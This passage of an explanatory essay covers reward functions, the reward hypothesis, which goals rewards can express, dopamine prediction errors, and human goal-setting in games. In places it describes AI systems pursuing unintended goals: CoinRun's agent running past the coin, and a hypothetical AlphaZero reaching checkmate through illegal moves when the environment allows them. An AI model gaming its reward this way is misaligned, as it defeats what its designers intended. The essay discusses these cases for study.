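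A mistaken forecast of reward is easier to distinguish from a different goal in KataGo than in many other programs. KataGo's search scores finished games by the rules, which provides a fixed standard for judging its estimates. A program that acts without looking ahead has no such standard during play. If the CoinRun program's value estimate is high at the end of the level, people can call that either a mistaken forecast or a different goal, and both descriptions predict that the program will run past the coin.

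## Which goals a reward can express

CoinRun's designers stated their goal correctly in the reward function, but the program still learned to pursue a different one. Other goals may be impossible to express in any reward function. According to Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, there are no such goals, because "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be "well thought of" as maximizing "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal".

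The reward hypothesis combines several claims, and a critic can accept one and reject another. A scalar is a single number, so a designer who wants a chess program to win and to play attractively has to put both aims on one scale. Rewards are summed, so a reward on move 20 counts the same whatever rewards came before it. The expected value is an average, so two policies with the same average return count as equally good, however much their results vary.

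### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals the hypothesis covers. They treat a goal as a ranking of prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible histories with their probabilities, such as a 60% chance of a win and a 40% chance of a loss. Their first four conditions are the axioms of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s:

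- *Completeness*: the goal ranks any two prospects, or rates them equal. It must settle whether a dull win is better than a brilliant draw, worse, or exactly as good.
- *Transitivity*: if a win is at least as good as a draw, and a draw at least as good as a loss, then a win is at least as good as a loss.
- *Independence*: mixing two prospects with the same third one does not change their order. A player who prefers a win to a draw must also prefer a 60% chance of a win to a 60% chance of a draw, if the other 40% is a loss in both cases.
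- *Continuity*: if a draw ranks between a win and a loss, some gamble between winning and losing is exactly as good as the draw.

A goal that meets these conditions can be turned into numbers. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) explain the method in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. It assigns 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. If a player rates a guaranteed draw equal to a 70% chance of winning and a 30% chance of losing, the draw is worth 0.7. Every prospect is then worth the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary, and on a scale from +1 to −1 the same draw would be worth 0.4 instead of the usual 0.

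This gives a number u for each complete game, not a reward for each move. A designer could pay out the change in u after every move, but the payment might then depend on the whole record of the game. Bowling and colleagues wanted a reward that depends only on the latest step, so they added a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. Let t be a step, and let A and B be two ways the game could continue after it. In terms of u, the condition is

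u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. An earlier step can reduce the difference between two continuations, but it cannot reverse their order. If a player prefers an attacking finish to a quiet one by 0.2, then after an exchange of queens the player must still prefer it by 0.2 or less, or be indifferent.

Bowling and colleagues proved that a goal meets all five conditions if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ such that

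u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and every later history h. The discount may differ from step to step. The ordinary goal of winning at chess passes easily, with a reward of 0 until the last move and no discount.

Because the theorem works in both directions, a designer who writes down a reward function accepts all five conditions, knowingly or not. The theorem does not show that every goal worth having meets them. Psychologists have found that people's choices often violate the first four, but Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behavior of someone pursuing it. For example, a player who misjudges the odds still wants to win. This reply is weaker if a person's goal itself still violates a condition after they have thought about it carefully.

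The numbers in a reward function also have no meaning apart from the ranking they produce. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares a reward function to a sentence and the preferences it expresses to the sentence's meaning. On this view, potential-based shaping rephrases a goal without changing its meaning.

### A goal that needs memory

Two years before the theorem, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found goals that no reward of this kind can express. For example, in a simplified game with two phases, the program can play each phase either aggressively or quietly, and the second phase starts from the same position either way. The designer wants the program to play both phases the same way, whether aggressively or quietly.

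Suppose the reward depends only on the current position and move. Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for aggressive play in the two phases, and q₁ and q₂ those for quiet play. Then

(a₁ + a₂) + (q₁ + q₂) = (a₁ + q₂) + (q₁ + a₂)

The left side adds up the returns of the two acceptable policies, and the right side adds up those of the two mixed ones. If both acceptable policies earned more than both mixed ones, the left side would be larger. It never is, so no reward can produce this ordering. Discounting does not change this, because it multiplies a₂ and q₂ by the same factor.

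Abel and colleagues give the opposite example, a task in which the program must choose a different action in each of two states. In another of their examples, the program must keep moving across a grid in any one direction.

Small changes to the goal can make it expressible. Suppose the designer accepts every policy except quiet play in both phases. A reward of 1 for each aggressive phase gives the acceptable policies 2, 1 and 1, and the bad one 0. But if the designer requires all three acceptable policies to earn the same, then a₁ = q₁ and a₂ = q₂, so the bad policy earns that amount too.

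The never-mix goal breaks the fifth condition because changing the first phase reverses the ranking of what follows. Aggressive play ranks higher after an aggressive first phase, and quiet play ranks higher after a quiet one.

The designer can solve this problem by adding memory to the state. If the state records how the program played the first phase, the designer can give a reward of 1 when the second phase matches it and 0 otherwise. AlphaZero's input similarly includes castling rights, which depend on earlier moves. In real chess, the position usually contains some evidence of how the program opened, and the reward could use that.

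A state that contained the whole game record would solve every problem of this kind, but the program would almost never see the same state twice, so designers look for a short summary of the record. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives conditions under which preferences over full histories still allow step-by-step calculation, and uses them to reduce the history to a state. A *reward machine* keeps a simpler record by switching between reward rules when certain events occur. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines can express rankings of policies that ordinary rewards cannot.

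Abel and colleagues also devised an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and this was more common when the policies in a set were very different. Random sets are unlike the goals designers have in mind, so these results are weak evidence of how often rewards fail to express real goals. Abel and colleagues also proved that a goal may need different rewards in different environments, which is a problem for a designer who does not know where the program will be used.

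### Never risking a loss

Suppose a player refuses any added risk of losing, however much it would improve the chance of winning. This player prefers a certain win to a certain draw, and a certain draw to any gamble that could end in a loss. No gamble between a win and a loss is exactly as good as the draw, so the goal violates the continuity condition, though it can meet the others.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show that two numbers are enough to express such a goal. The forbidden outcome gets (−1, 0), and every other outcome gets 0 followed by its ordinary value. The program compares averages of the first number and uses the second only to break ties. With 1 for a win and 0 for a draw, three moves might compare as follows:

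| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 0% | 1% | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0 | 0.20 |

The program chooses C and would choose B over A. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that a list of numbers compared in order can express any ranking that meets the other three von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

A single reward can only approximate this goal. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −M, the program will give up a certain draw for a likely win whenever the chance of losing is below 1/(1 + M). With M = 999, it accepts any risk of losing below 0.1%. In a finite game with known probabilities, a large enough M produces the right policy, but no value of M works for every game.

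In chess, it makes more sense to drop this goal than the axiom. Against a strong opponent, almost every move carries some estimated risk, and two estimates are rarely exactly equal, so the second number would hardly ever matter. The program would give up a near-certain win to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of losing. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that such strict priorities may be uncommon. They suggest using them for safety rules, such as keeping an AI system inside an isolated computing environment. Strict priority is easier to defend there, although small differences in estimated risk would still override everything else.

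A more moderate designer might ask the program to win as often as possible while losing at most 10% of its games. This goal violates independence. Let X be a 40% chance of winning, 50% of drawing and 10% of losing, and let Y be an 80% chance of winning and 20% of losing. X is better under this goal because Y exceeds the limit on losses. Now suppose a coin toss before each game makes it a draw half the time. X becomes 20% wins and 5% losses, and Y becomes 40% wins and 10% losses. Both are within the limit, so Y is now better because it wins more often.

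There is a good case for keeping this goal and giving up the axiom, because a team that has secured draws on some boards can reasonably take more risk on the others. But the best policy may then have to choose moves at random, and may depend on the positions from which games start. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that strict priorities avoid both complications.

A designer who wants steady results faces a related problem. Suppose a program scores 0 or 1 with equal probability in one game, then chooses whether to score 0 or 1 in the next. The designer wants to maximize the average total minus three times the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 gives 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first result gives 1, because the total is always 1 and the variance is zero. That strategy requires the program to remember the first result. Adding memory solves that problem, but penalizing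 variance also violates independence, because variance depends on all the results that might have occurred.

### Winning beautifully

A preference for beautiful wins can meet all the conditions. Judges could score each finished game from 0 to 1, and the designer could add half their score to the reward for a win. The judges would need to see the whole game, because a queen sacrifice is a blunder if the player gains nothing from it. The final position doesn't show how the game was played, so the state again needs a memory of the earlier moves.

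The judges could still have preferences that no scores can represent. Suppose they prefer game 1 to game 2 for its originality, game 2 to game 3 for its accuracy, and game 3 to game 1 for its drama. These preferences violate transitivity, and no scores fit them because game 1 would need both a higher and a lower score than game 3. The judges should revise their goal, since it doesn't make any of the three games the best.

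They might also be unable to compare a patient endgame with a wild attack. That violates completeness, but it is harder to call a mistake.

### Aims that cannot be traded off

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang to question completeness. Two things are *incommensurable* if no common unit measures both, and it is hard to think of one for a walk on the beach and breakfast. Two things are *incomparable* if neither is better and they are not equally good, which may be true of happiness and justice. Chang observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length.

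*Three Dogmas* concludes that a reward function rules out both incomparable and incommensurable values. Completeness alone rules out only incomparable values. When a goal also meets the other von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, break-even gambles put everything on one scale, and this common unit rules out incommensurable values.

Slightly improving one of two options can show whether they are equally good or incomparable. Suppose a coach wants a chess program that wins and also teaches. One program wins 70% of its games but explains little, and another wins 50% and explains its moves well. The coach cannot say which is better. If the coach considered them equally good, raising the first program's win rate to 71% would make it the better one. If the coach still cannot decide, the programs were incomparable, and the goal is incomplete.

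A description of what the coach wants should drop the completeness axiom. The coach has made no error, and Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that utility theory can do without the axiom. But the program still has to choose a move, and whoever writes a single reward for it decides how many wins a good explanation is worth, perhaps without noticing. *Three Dogmas* recommends continuing to use rewards while keeping their limits in mind and staying open to other ways of describing goals.

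### "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes a different claim from the reward hypothesis, although Sutton is a co-author. It proposes that intelligence and its abilities, such as perception, language and planning, can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. This claim is about which abilities an agent would develop by maximizing a reward, not which goals a reward can express. It could hold even if some goals can't be expressed as rewards, because maximizing a reward for another goal might still require all these abilities.

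Silver and colleagues argue that a simple reward is enough for intelligence to develop if the environment is rich. The claim would be trivial if the designer could reward each ability directly, for example by rewarding every grammatical sentence. Their example is an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it would have to recognize pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help, and perhaps found a company. Many other rewards would require the same abilities, so the choice of reward may have little effect on whether intelligence develops, though it greatly affects what the agent does with that intelligence.

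Their main example is Go, where researchers had treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero learned all four together from a reward for winning.

Silver and colleagues argue that an agent can learn from a reward that is only a single number, despite the objection that it carries too little information. The agent can learn to predict its rewards and observations, and these predictions provide richer signals, as value estimates do in chess. They also dispute the objection that recorded data might be enough without any reward, arguing that an agent could not learn how to build a nut harvester from recordings of squirrels collecting nuts. They give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need.

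The evidence is much narrower than the claim. Go has fixed rules, a perfect simulator and an opponent that improves along with the program. Language models trained with rewards have broader abilities, but they are a poor test of the claim because they first learned many of those abilities from human text.

### One reward or several

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single reward can produce some abilities and may suffice for a game like Go. In other settings, they argue, agents have conflicting aims, as animals have hunger, thirst and pain, and should receive a separate reward for each. Some readers called this a straw man because the hypothesis, as Silver and colleagues state it, does not say that reward is a single number. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* replies that Silver and colleagues define reward as a scalar later in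 their paper.

Silver and colleagues had written that one reward can represent a weighted combination of aims. Vamplew and colleagues respond that weighting cannot reach every good compromise. Suppose three policies always produce games with these scores:

| Policy | Accuracy | Beauty |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Beautiful | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Balanced | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If the weights add up to 1, the balanced policy always earns 0.45, while the better of the other two earns at least 0.5, so no choice of weights makes the balanced policy the best of the three.

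This rules out weighted sums, but not all single rewards. The designer could set the reward at the end of each game to the lower of the two scores, and the balanced policy would then receive 0.45 and the others 0.1. A single reward fails if the goal is to balance the two scores' averages over many games, because that goal violates independence, as the limit on losses did.

Separate rewards can also express goals that otherwise require memory. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that several rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. In the two-phase game, one reward could give +1 for aggression in the first phase and −1 for aggression in the second, and another could do the reverse. Consistent play scores 0 on both, and mixed play scores −1 on one of them, so the designer can rule out mixed play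 by requiring that neither total fall below 0. This test works only for deterministic policies, because a program that tossed a coin between the two mixed styles would average 0 on both rewards and pass.

A more practical advantage of learning a separate estimate for each aim is that the program can adapt quickly when the designer changes the aims' weights. A program trained only on the total may have to learn again. KataGo predicts the winner and the score separately, which gives it part of this flexibility.

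Vamplew and colleagues also argue that maximizing a single reward would be too dangerous in a generally intelligent system. Keeping rewards separate helps a designer notice when a program sacrifices one aim for another, which can be hidden when the rewards are added together. But each reward can still be wrong, and someone has to decide what the program does when the rewards conflict.

Designers who need a single number can at least check the trade-offs it implies. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes training language models that search for information, with a reward for answer quality and a bonus of up to 0.25 for progress in finding relevant material. The bonus can reverse the ranking of two answers whose scores differ by less than 0.25, but it cannot lift a completely wrong answer above a perfect one. Before training with the combined reward, the researchers tried several bonus sizes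 on 2,617 pairs of saved attempts with unequal answer scores and counted how often each size reversed the order.

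## The goals people pursue

A chess program's designers write down its reward function, so anyone can read it. Nobody has written one for people, so if people maximize a reward, it has to come from inside them, and researchers can only infer it from their behavior and brain activity.

In *Reinforcement learning: A brief guide for philosophers of mind*, Julia Haas, a philosopher at DeepMind, writes that a video game awards points, but nothing in the outside world does the same for a person eating an apple. The person senses the taste, just as they sense the apple's color, and something in the person has to give the taste a value. The researchers Juechems and Summerfield call this the "paradox of reward".

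*Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) treats the learning agent as only one part of a person or animal. The rest of the body, including the parts of the brain that produce a reward signal, then belongs to the agent's environment. The same glass of water can produce a strong signal in a thirsty person and a weak one in someone who has just had a drink. This explains where a reward could come from, but not whether the brain calculates one or what it depends on.

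### Dopamine and prediction errors

The best-known evidence that brains learn from something like reward involves dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys with the errors that drive temporal-difference learning. Each error is the reward received plus the new estimate of future reward, minus the old estimate.

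Suppose a light always comes on shortly before a monkey gets some juice, which has a reward of 1. The monkey cannot predict when the light will come on, and there is no discount. The errors are:

| Event | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| The light comes on | 0 | 1 |
| The juice arrives | 1 | 0 |
| The juice fails to arrive | 0 | −1 |

After learning, the light raises the estimate from 0 to 1, so the error occurs when the light comes on. The monkey has already predicted the juice's reward of 1, so the error is 0 when the juice arrives. If the juice does not come, the estimate falls from 1 to 0 with no reward to offset the drop, so the error is -1.

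*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that between 55% and 80% of the neurons in these experiments fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward, did not react to a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward was missing. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* explains that when a reward is late, the neurons' activity falls at the moment the reward was due and rises when it arrives.

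The dopamine signal resembles the error, δ, rather than the reward, r, because the neurons stop reacting to the juice even though the monkey still gets it. In this theory, dopamine corrects predictions of reward, although people often call it the brain's reward. The brain would also need something that serves as r, and the recordings do not show why juice has a value.

Later experiments tested whether dopamine causes learning or only accompanies it. They used an effect called blocking, which Leon Kamin discovered in rats. Once a rat has learned that one cue predicts food, it learns little about a second cue presented with the first, because the food is no longer a surprise. Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats during this training, and the rats did learn about the second cue. Other researchers found that briefly silencing these neurons had the same effect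 as a disappointing result. Both findings fit the theory that dopamine acts as an error signal.

### Challenges to the theory

Many dopamine neurons do not follow the pattern in the table. Dudhabhate and Costa find it most clearly in neurons that connect one area of the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain. Even there, dopamine rose steadily in a 2013 experiment as animals approached a reward they fully expected, although the error should have stayed near zero. Researchers can explain this by assuming that the brain's value estimates rise more and more steeply near the goal.

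Other findings are harder to explain as errors in predicting a single value. Some dopamine neurons react when one reward replaces another of about the same worth. Dopamine also plays a part in learning that one neutral event follows another, even without a reward. Some researchers propose that the brain keeps several value functions at once. Others think dopamine signals errors in many kinds of predictions, including some unrelated to value. Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, object that earlier models gave the brain a fixed way of measuring time after each cue, which would be impractical for many cues. In their model, the brain learns how to represent time.

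A recent experiment raises questions about how the learning itself works. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a short tone. One group waited 60 seconds between a reward and the next tone, and the other waited 600 seconds. Mice in the first group needed an average of 94 rewards before they began licking in response to the tone, while those in the second needed 8.8. A dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 rewards in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

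Both groups needed about the same total time, so nine out of ten rewards on the faster schedule added nothing. Temporal-difference learning could match the results with a step size ten times larger for the second group, but the standard theory gives no reason to change it. Burke and colleagues favor a model in which each reward triggers a search backwards for the cues that came before it. They found the same rule when mice learned to expect a shock, though all these experiments involved simple links between a cue and an outcome.

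The dispute is not settled. Qian and colleagues tested whether animals learn by predicting forward from a cue or by looking back from a reward, and concluded in favor of predicting forward. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that Qian and colleagues overlooked how animals can treat several cues for the same reward as one. New work also continues to support the standard theory. For example, *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* proposes how neurons could calculate the error.

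Even if the standard theory is right, it describes a way of learning that works with any reward. TD-Gammon used the same kind of error to learn backgammon, and its designer could have taught it to lose by rewarding losses.

### What evolution rewards

Sutton and Barto write that evolution gave animals their reward signals, much as a designer gives a program its reward signal. Evolution favors animals that leave surviving offspring, but an animal cannot observe its own reproductive success, so it cannot learn from it directly. It can taste its food, though, and for its ancestors certain tastes usually indicated good nutrition. Sutton and Barto note that such a reward can be harmful in an environment unlike the one in which it evolved. A taste for sugar, for example, is more helpful to a person who has to search for fruit than to one who can easily buy sweets.

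Barto compares the link between taste and reproductive success to the link between a value and a reward. A good opening move in backgammon gets a high value because it helps to predict a win many moves later, and sweetness became rewarding because it helped to predict survival. If a value is too high, TD-Gammon lowers it after a few more games, but a person whose doctor advises against sugar still likes it, because evolution changes the reward only over generations.

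Evolution has no intentions, so people are not malfunctioning when their desires fail to increase their number of descendants. A couple who use contraception, for example, are successfully pursuing their own goals. By contrast, when a chess program captures pieces but loses the game, its designer can say that the reward was wrong, because the designer wanted the program to win.

Evolution can also build in only those rewards that stayed useful for many generations. In Barto's example, animals might evolve to find certain features of a landscape rewarding if food was usually found near them, while each animal has to learn for itself where the food is this year. Chess is too recent for evolution to have produced a reward for checkmate, so any evolved reward that leads people to play chess must be much more general.

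### Intrinsic motivation

Psychologists call behavior *intrinsically motivated* if a person or animal does it for its own sake, and *extrinsically motivated* if they do it for a separate reward, such as money or a prize. In the mid-20th century, many psychologists followed Clark Hull in tracing all motivation to bodily needs. On this view, a monkey could come to enjoy exploring only because exploring had led to food, just as a value estimate rises for positions that lead to a win.

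Barto reviews evidence that animals don't explore only because they have learned to associate exploring with food. Hungry rats sometimes explored a new place instead of eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach one. Monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window, and others worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without being fed for it. If these activities had appealed to the animals only through an association with food, the appeal should have faded when no food followed, but it lasted. Children also begin to explore so soon after birth that they have had little time to learn that exploring brings rewards.

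Dember and colleagues put rats in a figure-eight runway with horizontal stripes on the walls of one loop and vertical stripes on the other. To a running rat, vertical stripes pass by as a changing pattern, while horizontal ones look much the same all the way round. Rats that first preferred the horizontal stripes later spent most of their time with the vertical ones, but rats rarely switched in the other direction, so novelty alone does not explain the preference. Dember and Earl suggested that animals prefer things slightly more complex than they are used to, and that experience gradually raises this level. A chess player who gets bored with easy wins and looks for a stronger opponent fits this description.

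Robert White proposed in 1959 that exploring, handling things and playing all serve a general urge to deal effectively with one's surroundings. Barto finds this idea useful for designing programs, because a program that has learned many skills can combine them when it meets a new problem. An exploration bonus is a simple way to reward a program for exploring. This bonus differs from ordinary learning from surprise. AlphaZero corrects its network when a result differs from its forecast, but it receives no extra reward for finding positions where its forecasts are poor.

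Intrinsic rewards may also help animals survive and reproduce. In computer experiments by Singh and colleagues, simulated animals could do better with a reward that included more than their basic needs. Barto concludes that there is no sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation. Play helps survival as eating does, but through a longer and less certain chain of effects. On this account, curiosity is a reward like any other, so its existence does not show that people do something other than maximize reward.

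### A person and a program at the chessboard

When a person plays against AlphaZero, the rules define a win in the same way for both players. AlphaZero plays to win because its designers chose that reward, while the person chose to play and can also choose a private target, such as surviving for 40 moves. People's choice of goals is still guided by likes and dislikes, most of which they did not choose. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* reports on a discussion in which Sutton and Haas pointed out that a person who likes pizza cannot simply decide to dislike it. A program could also set itself tasks within a larger purpose, which Sutton and Barto list among the problems that researchers still have to solve. The difference in who sets the goal therefore lies mainly in how designers build programs today.

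The person can also give up the goal in the middle of a game, perhaps to let a friend catch a train. AlphaZero would need its network retrained before it stopped playing to win. Rats adapt more quickly. In an experiment by Mollenauer that Barto describes, hungry rats learned to run along an alley for food. When she tested some of them after they had eaten, they ran more slowly at once, without first having to learn that the food was now less enjoyable. But a designer could build a program that takes its current goal as an input and plans accordingly, and it would also adapt at once.

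It is less clear whether a program could revise its deepest goals, as people seem to. Someone may look back on ten years of chess and decide that it took too much time from their family. A program can judge one goal by another, but if it has only a single reward, it has nothing else to judge that reward by. People differ in kind from such a program if they can change what they ultimately value by reasoning about it, but not if they only discover that another life would bring more of the same inner reward.

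The number of goals is easier to change, because designers can give a program several rewards, or a different one for each situation. AlphaZero is trained only to win, while a human player may also want to impress a spectator, learn an opening and get home for dinner. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, describe human goals as built from smaller ones, dependent on the situation, and changing over time.

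People may have aims that cannot be compared on a common scale, and no single reward could represent these. Haas describes research that suggests otherwise, from neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make economic choices. Experimenters ask people to choose between offers that differ in money, effort or delay, infer how much they value each offer, and find brain activity that matches those values. This suggests that the brain often uses a common scale. It does not show that the scale covers everything, because people who must choose between two options will pick one even if neither is better.

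The person also represents the goal in concepts, and can explain checkmate to a child, distinguish it from stalemate, and invent a version of chess in which stalemate wins. AlphaZero receives its reward as a number, and its network does not need the idea that this number stands for winning a game. The network contains information about material and king safety, but it cannot use this information to describe or reconsider its task. Language models can describe and reconsider their tasks in words, so this difference is also one of degree. However, a model's words may have little influence on its moves, and the same can be true of people.

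### Trying to win and wanting to play

The question of whether an activity matters apart from its result applies to games in general. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole and could carry it there by hand, but the rules require a club, which works much less well. The golfer accepts the rules because golf would not exist without them.

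Suits argues that every game has a goal that a person could in principle reach without obeying its rules. He includes chess, even though nobody can explain checkmate without mentioning how the pieces move. He describes the goal of chess as an arrangement of the pieces in which, by the rules, the enemy king cannot escape. A player needs the rules to recognize this arrangement but could produce it with illegal moves, for example by shifting a rook while the opponent is looking away. Chess players therefore have a goal and a separate set of restrictions on how to reach it, just as golfers do.

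C. Thi Nguyen builds on this in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) by distinguishing two reasons for trying to win. In *achievement play*, the player values winning, either for itself or for what it brings. In *striving play*, the player temporarily takes on the aim of winning because the struggle is worthwhile. Both kinds of player try hard during the game, but they want different things from it, so they act differently before and after it.

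Achievement players and striving players may choose different opponents. Suppose a player can face either a weak opponent, whom they would beat 95% of the time, or an equal one. With no draws and a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the expected reward is 0.90 against the weak opponent and 0 against the equal one. An achievement player who counts every win the same should choose the weak opponent. A striving player will probably choose the equal one and then do everything possible to win. Nguyen gives the example of someone who refuses to study a strategy guide because it would spoil the games they play at home, which would make no sense if winning were their purpose.

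A designer who wanted a program to play like this could divide it into two parts. One would choose games and opponents by how good a struggle they were likely to offer, and the other would choose moves only by their chance of winning. Simply rewarding the program for an exciting struggle would not work, because it might then avoid a winning move to keep the game close, which a striving player would not do. The two-part design reproduces the behavior, so in this respect the difference between a person and AlphaZero is again one of design. But people also enjoy the struggle, or find it worthwhile, and nothing in the design shows that the program would. If something can matter only to a being with some kind of experience, the difference may be one of kind, and changing the reward would not settle the question.

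A parent who deliberately loses to a young child is not fully playing chess by Suits's definition. Suits calls someone who moves the pieces legally without trying to reach the goal a trifler. In Nguyen's terms, the parent has put aside the aim of winning because it does not serve the parent's purpose in playing, which is to give the child a good time. A parent who instead removes his or her own queen before the game and then tries to win keeps both the aim and the purpose. AlphaZero could not choose to do either, but a designer could easily train it to lose by rewarding it when the child wins.

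In the other case, someone offers a player a certain win by cheating, perhaps by secretly passing on a computer's moves. A striving player has no reason to accept, since they would no longer have to struggle to win. Neither does an achievement player who wants to be the better player, because winning with a computer's help wouldn't show that they were. Someone who wants the prize money or wants to appear to have won does have a reason to accept. For Suits, a cheat is not really playing, because they pursue the goal without accepting the restrictions.

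AlphaZero cannot cheat in this way because its code allows only legal moves. If its environment allowed illegal moves and it received +1 whenever the enemy king had no escape, training would favor moving the pieces directly into such a position. AlphaZero would then reach the goal that Suits describes without playing chess. The designer could add a penalty for illegal moves, so a reward may still be able to express fair play. But the example shows that "+1 for a win" leaves out much of what a player means by winning, and that the rules of the environment normally supply the rest.

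### Goals as programs

People also invent their own goals. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) mention a man who set out to park in every space of a supermarket's parking lot. To study such goals, they built a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked participants to make up a game that one person could play there and score. They collected 98 games and translated each by hand into a small programming language.

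Each program describes how to play and how to calculate the score, and may also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends. One participant's game involved throwing a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. The program for such a game computes the score from a record of everything the player did. It needs memory because the score depends on events happening in a certain order. The parking goal also requires memory, because the program has to keep track of which spaces the man has already used.

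The games followed common sense about objects. Participants threw balls and stacked blocks. A few threw blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls. They also built their games largely from the same parts. Davidson and colleagues counted 126 kinds of expression in the programs, ignoring which objects were involved. The five most common kinds made up almost half of all uses, and 63 kinds appeared only once.

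They then built a model to invent new games. It scores how human a game seems using a weighted sum of 89 features of the game's program, such as its size and whether any part is redundant. The model learned the weights by comparing the 98 real games with versions that the researchers had randomly damaged. It then made small random changes to existing programs and kept the ones with the best scores, while making sure the collection stayed varied. Of the 2,000 games it produced, 1,889 scored higher than the lowest-scoring real game.

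That test uses the model's own standard, so 100 new participants also rated games made by people and games made by the model, without knowing which were which. They gave 892 sets of ratings on seven qualities, including how fun, creative and human-like each game was. When a model's game was of the same general type as a person's game, the ratings showed no statistically significant differences. Raters found the model's games of types that no person had made harder to understand, less fun and less human-like than people's games. Some of these games combined sensible parts that did not belong together, such as throwing a golf ball and placing blocks.

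This is good evidence that a program can express many goals that people make up, including some that need a memory of earlier events. But the sample favors this conclusion, because the participants had to invent games with a score. Being a good friend has no such requirement, and it is much harder to say what a program for that goal would count. The model also generates goals it has no use for, and it does not explain why a person would adopt one game, get tired of it and make up another.

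### How goals affect learning and perception

Most theories of learning begin with a reward that someone has already chosen. In *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (2023), the psychologists Gaia Molinaro and Anne Collins argue that this leaves out an important step, because a person's goal affects all the main parts of the learning problem: which features of a situation they notice, which actions they consider, and which results they count as a success. For example, a chess player who wants to win treats the loss of a queen as a disaster, but might welcome the same loss when the goal is to teach a pupil to attack.

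Molinaro and Collins therefore treat choosing a goal as a decision that people also learn to make. In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2022) found evidence that a goal can create something like a reward. Volunteers learned from unfamiliar images that stood for success but had no value of their own, and brain scans showed reward-like signals in areas linked to dopamine. In such cases the reward seems to follow from the goal, whereas a program's designer chooses the reward and the program learns what to aim for.

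*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) goes further and proposes that goals determine what counts as a state. Someone who wants to cross a road needs to notice the crossing and the signal, while someone who wants a taxi needs to notice which cars are available taxis. The designers of a chess program decide in advance what counts as a state, including the positions of the pieces and the castling rights, and set a fixed reward for the result.

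In their theory, an *experience* is a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Distributions that the goal ranks as equally good form a *telic state*, from the Greek word for an end or purpose. If a person only wants to reach the park, all routes there belong to the same telic state. If the person also wants coffee on the way, routes that pass a café belong to a different telic state from those that don't.

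Suppose two styles of play each win 60% of games and lose the rest, one through early attacks and the other in long endgames. A player who only wants to win has no reason to prefer either style, but one who also wants to practice endgames has a reason to choose the second.

An ordinary reward function could lead to the same choices, because it can give the same reward to situations that differ in irrelevant ways. Amir and colleagues' proposal matters more for how people learn, since someone who ignores irrelevant differences has less to remember and can apply a lesson more widely. The contrast with chess programs is also limited. AlphaZero's inputs are fixed, but its network learned to pick out the features that help to predict the result, and it would have learned to pick out others with a different reward. The theory still needs an experiment in which it predicts something that a standard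 model with a well-chosen state does not.

### Could an inner reward explain human goals?

A defender of the reward hypothesis can accept nearly everything above. On this view, evolution gave people a set of inner rewards, perhaps including food, company, approval and the satisfaction of getting better at something. Everything else people pursue appeals to them because it predicts these rewards. A person might value winning at chess only for this reason, much as a rook has value for AlphaZero only because it helps win the game.

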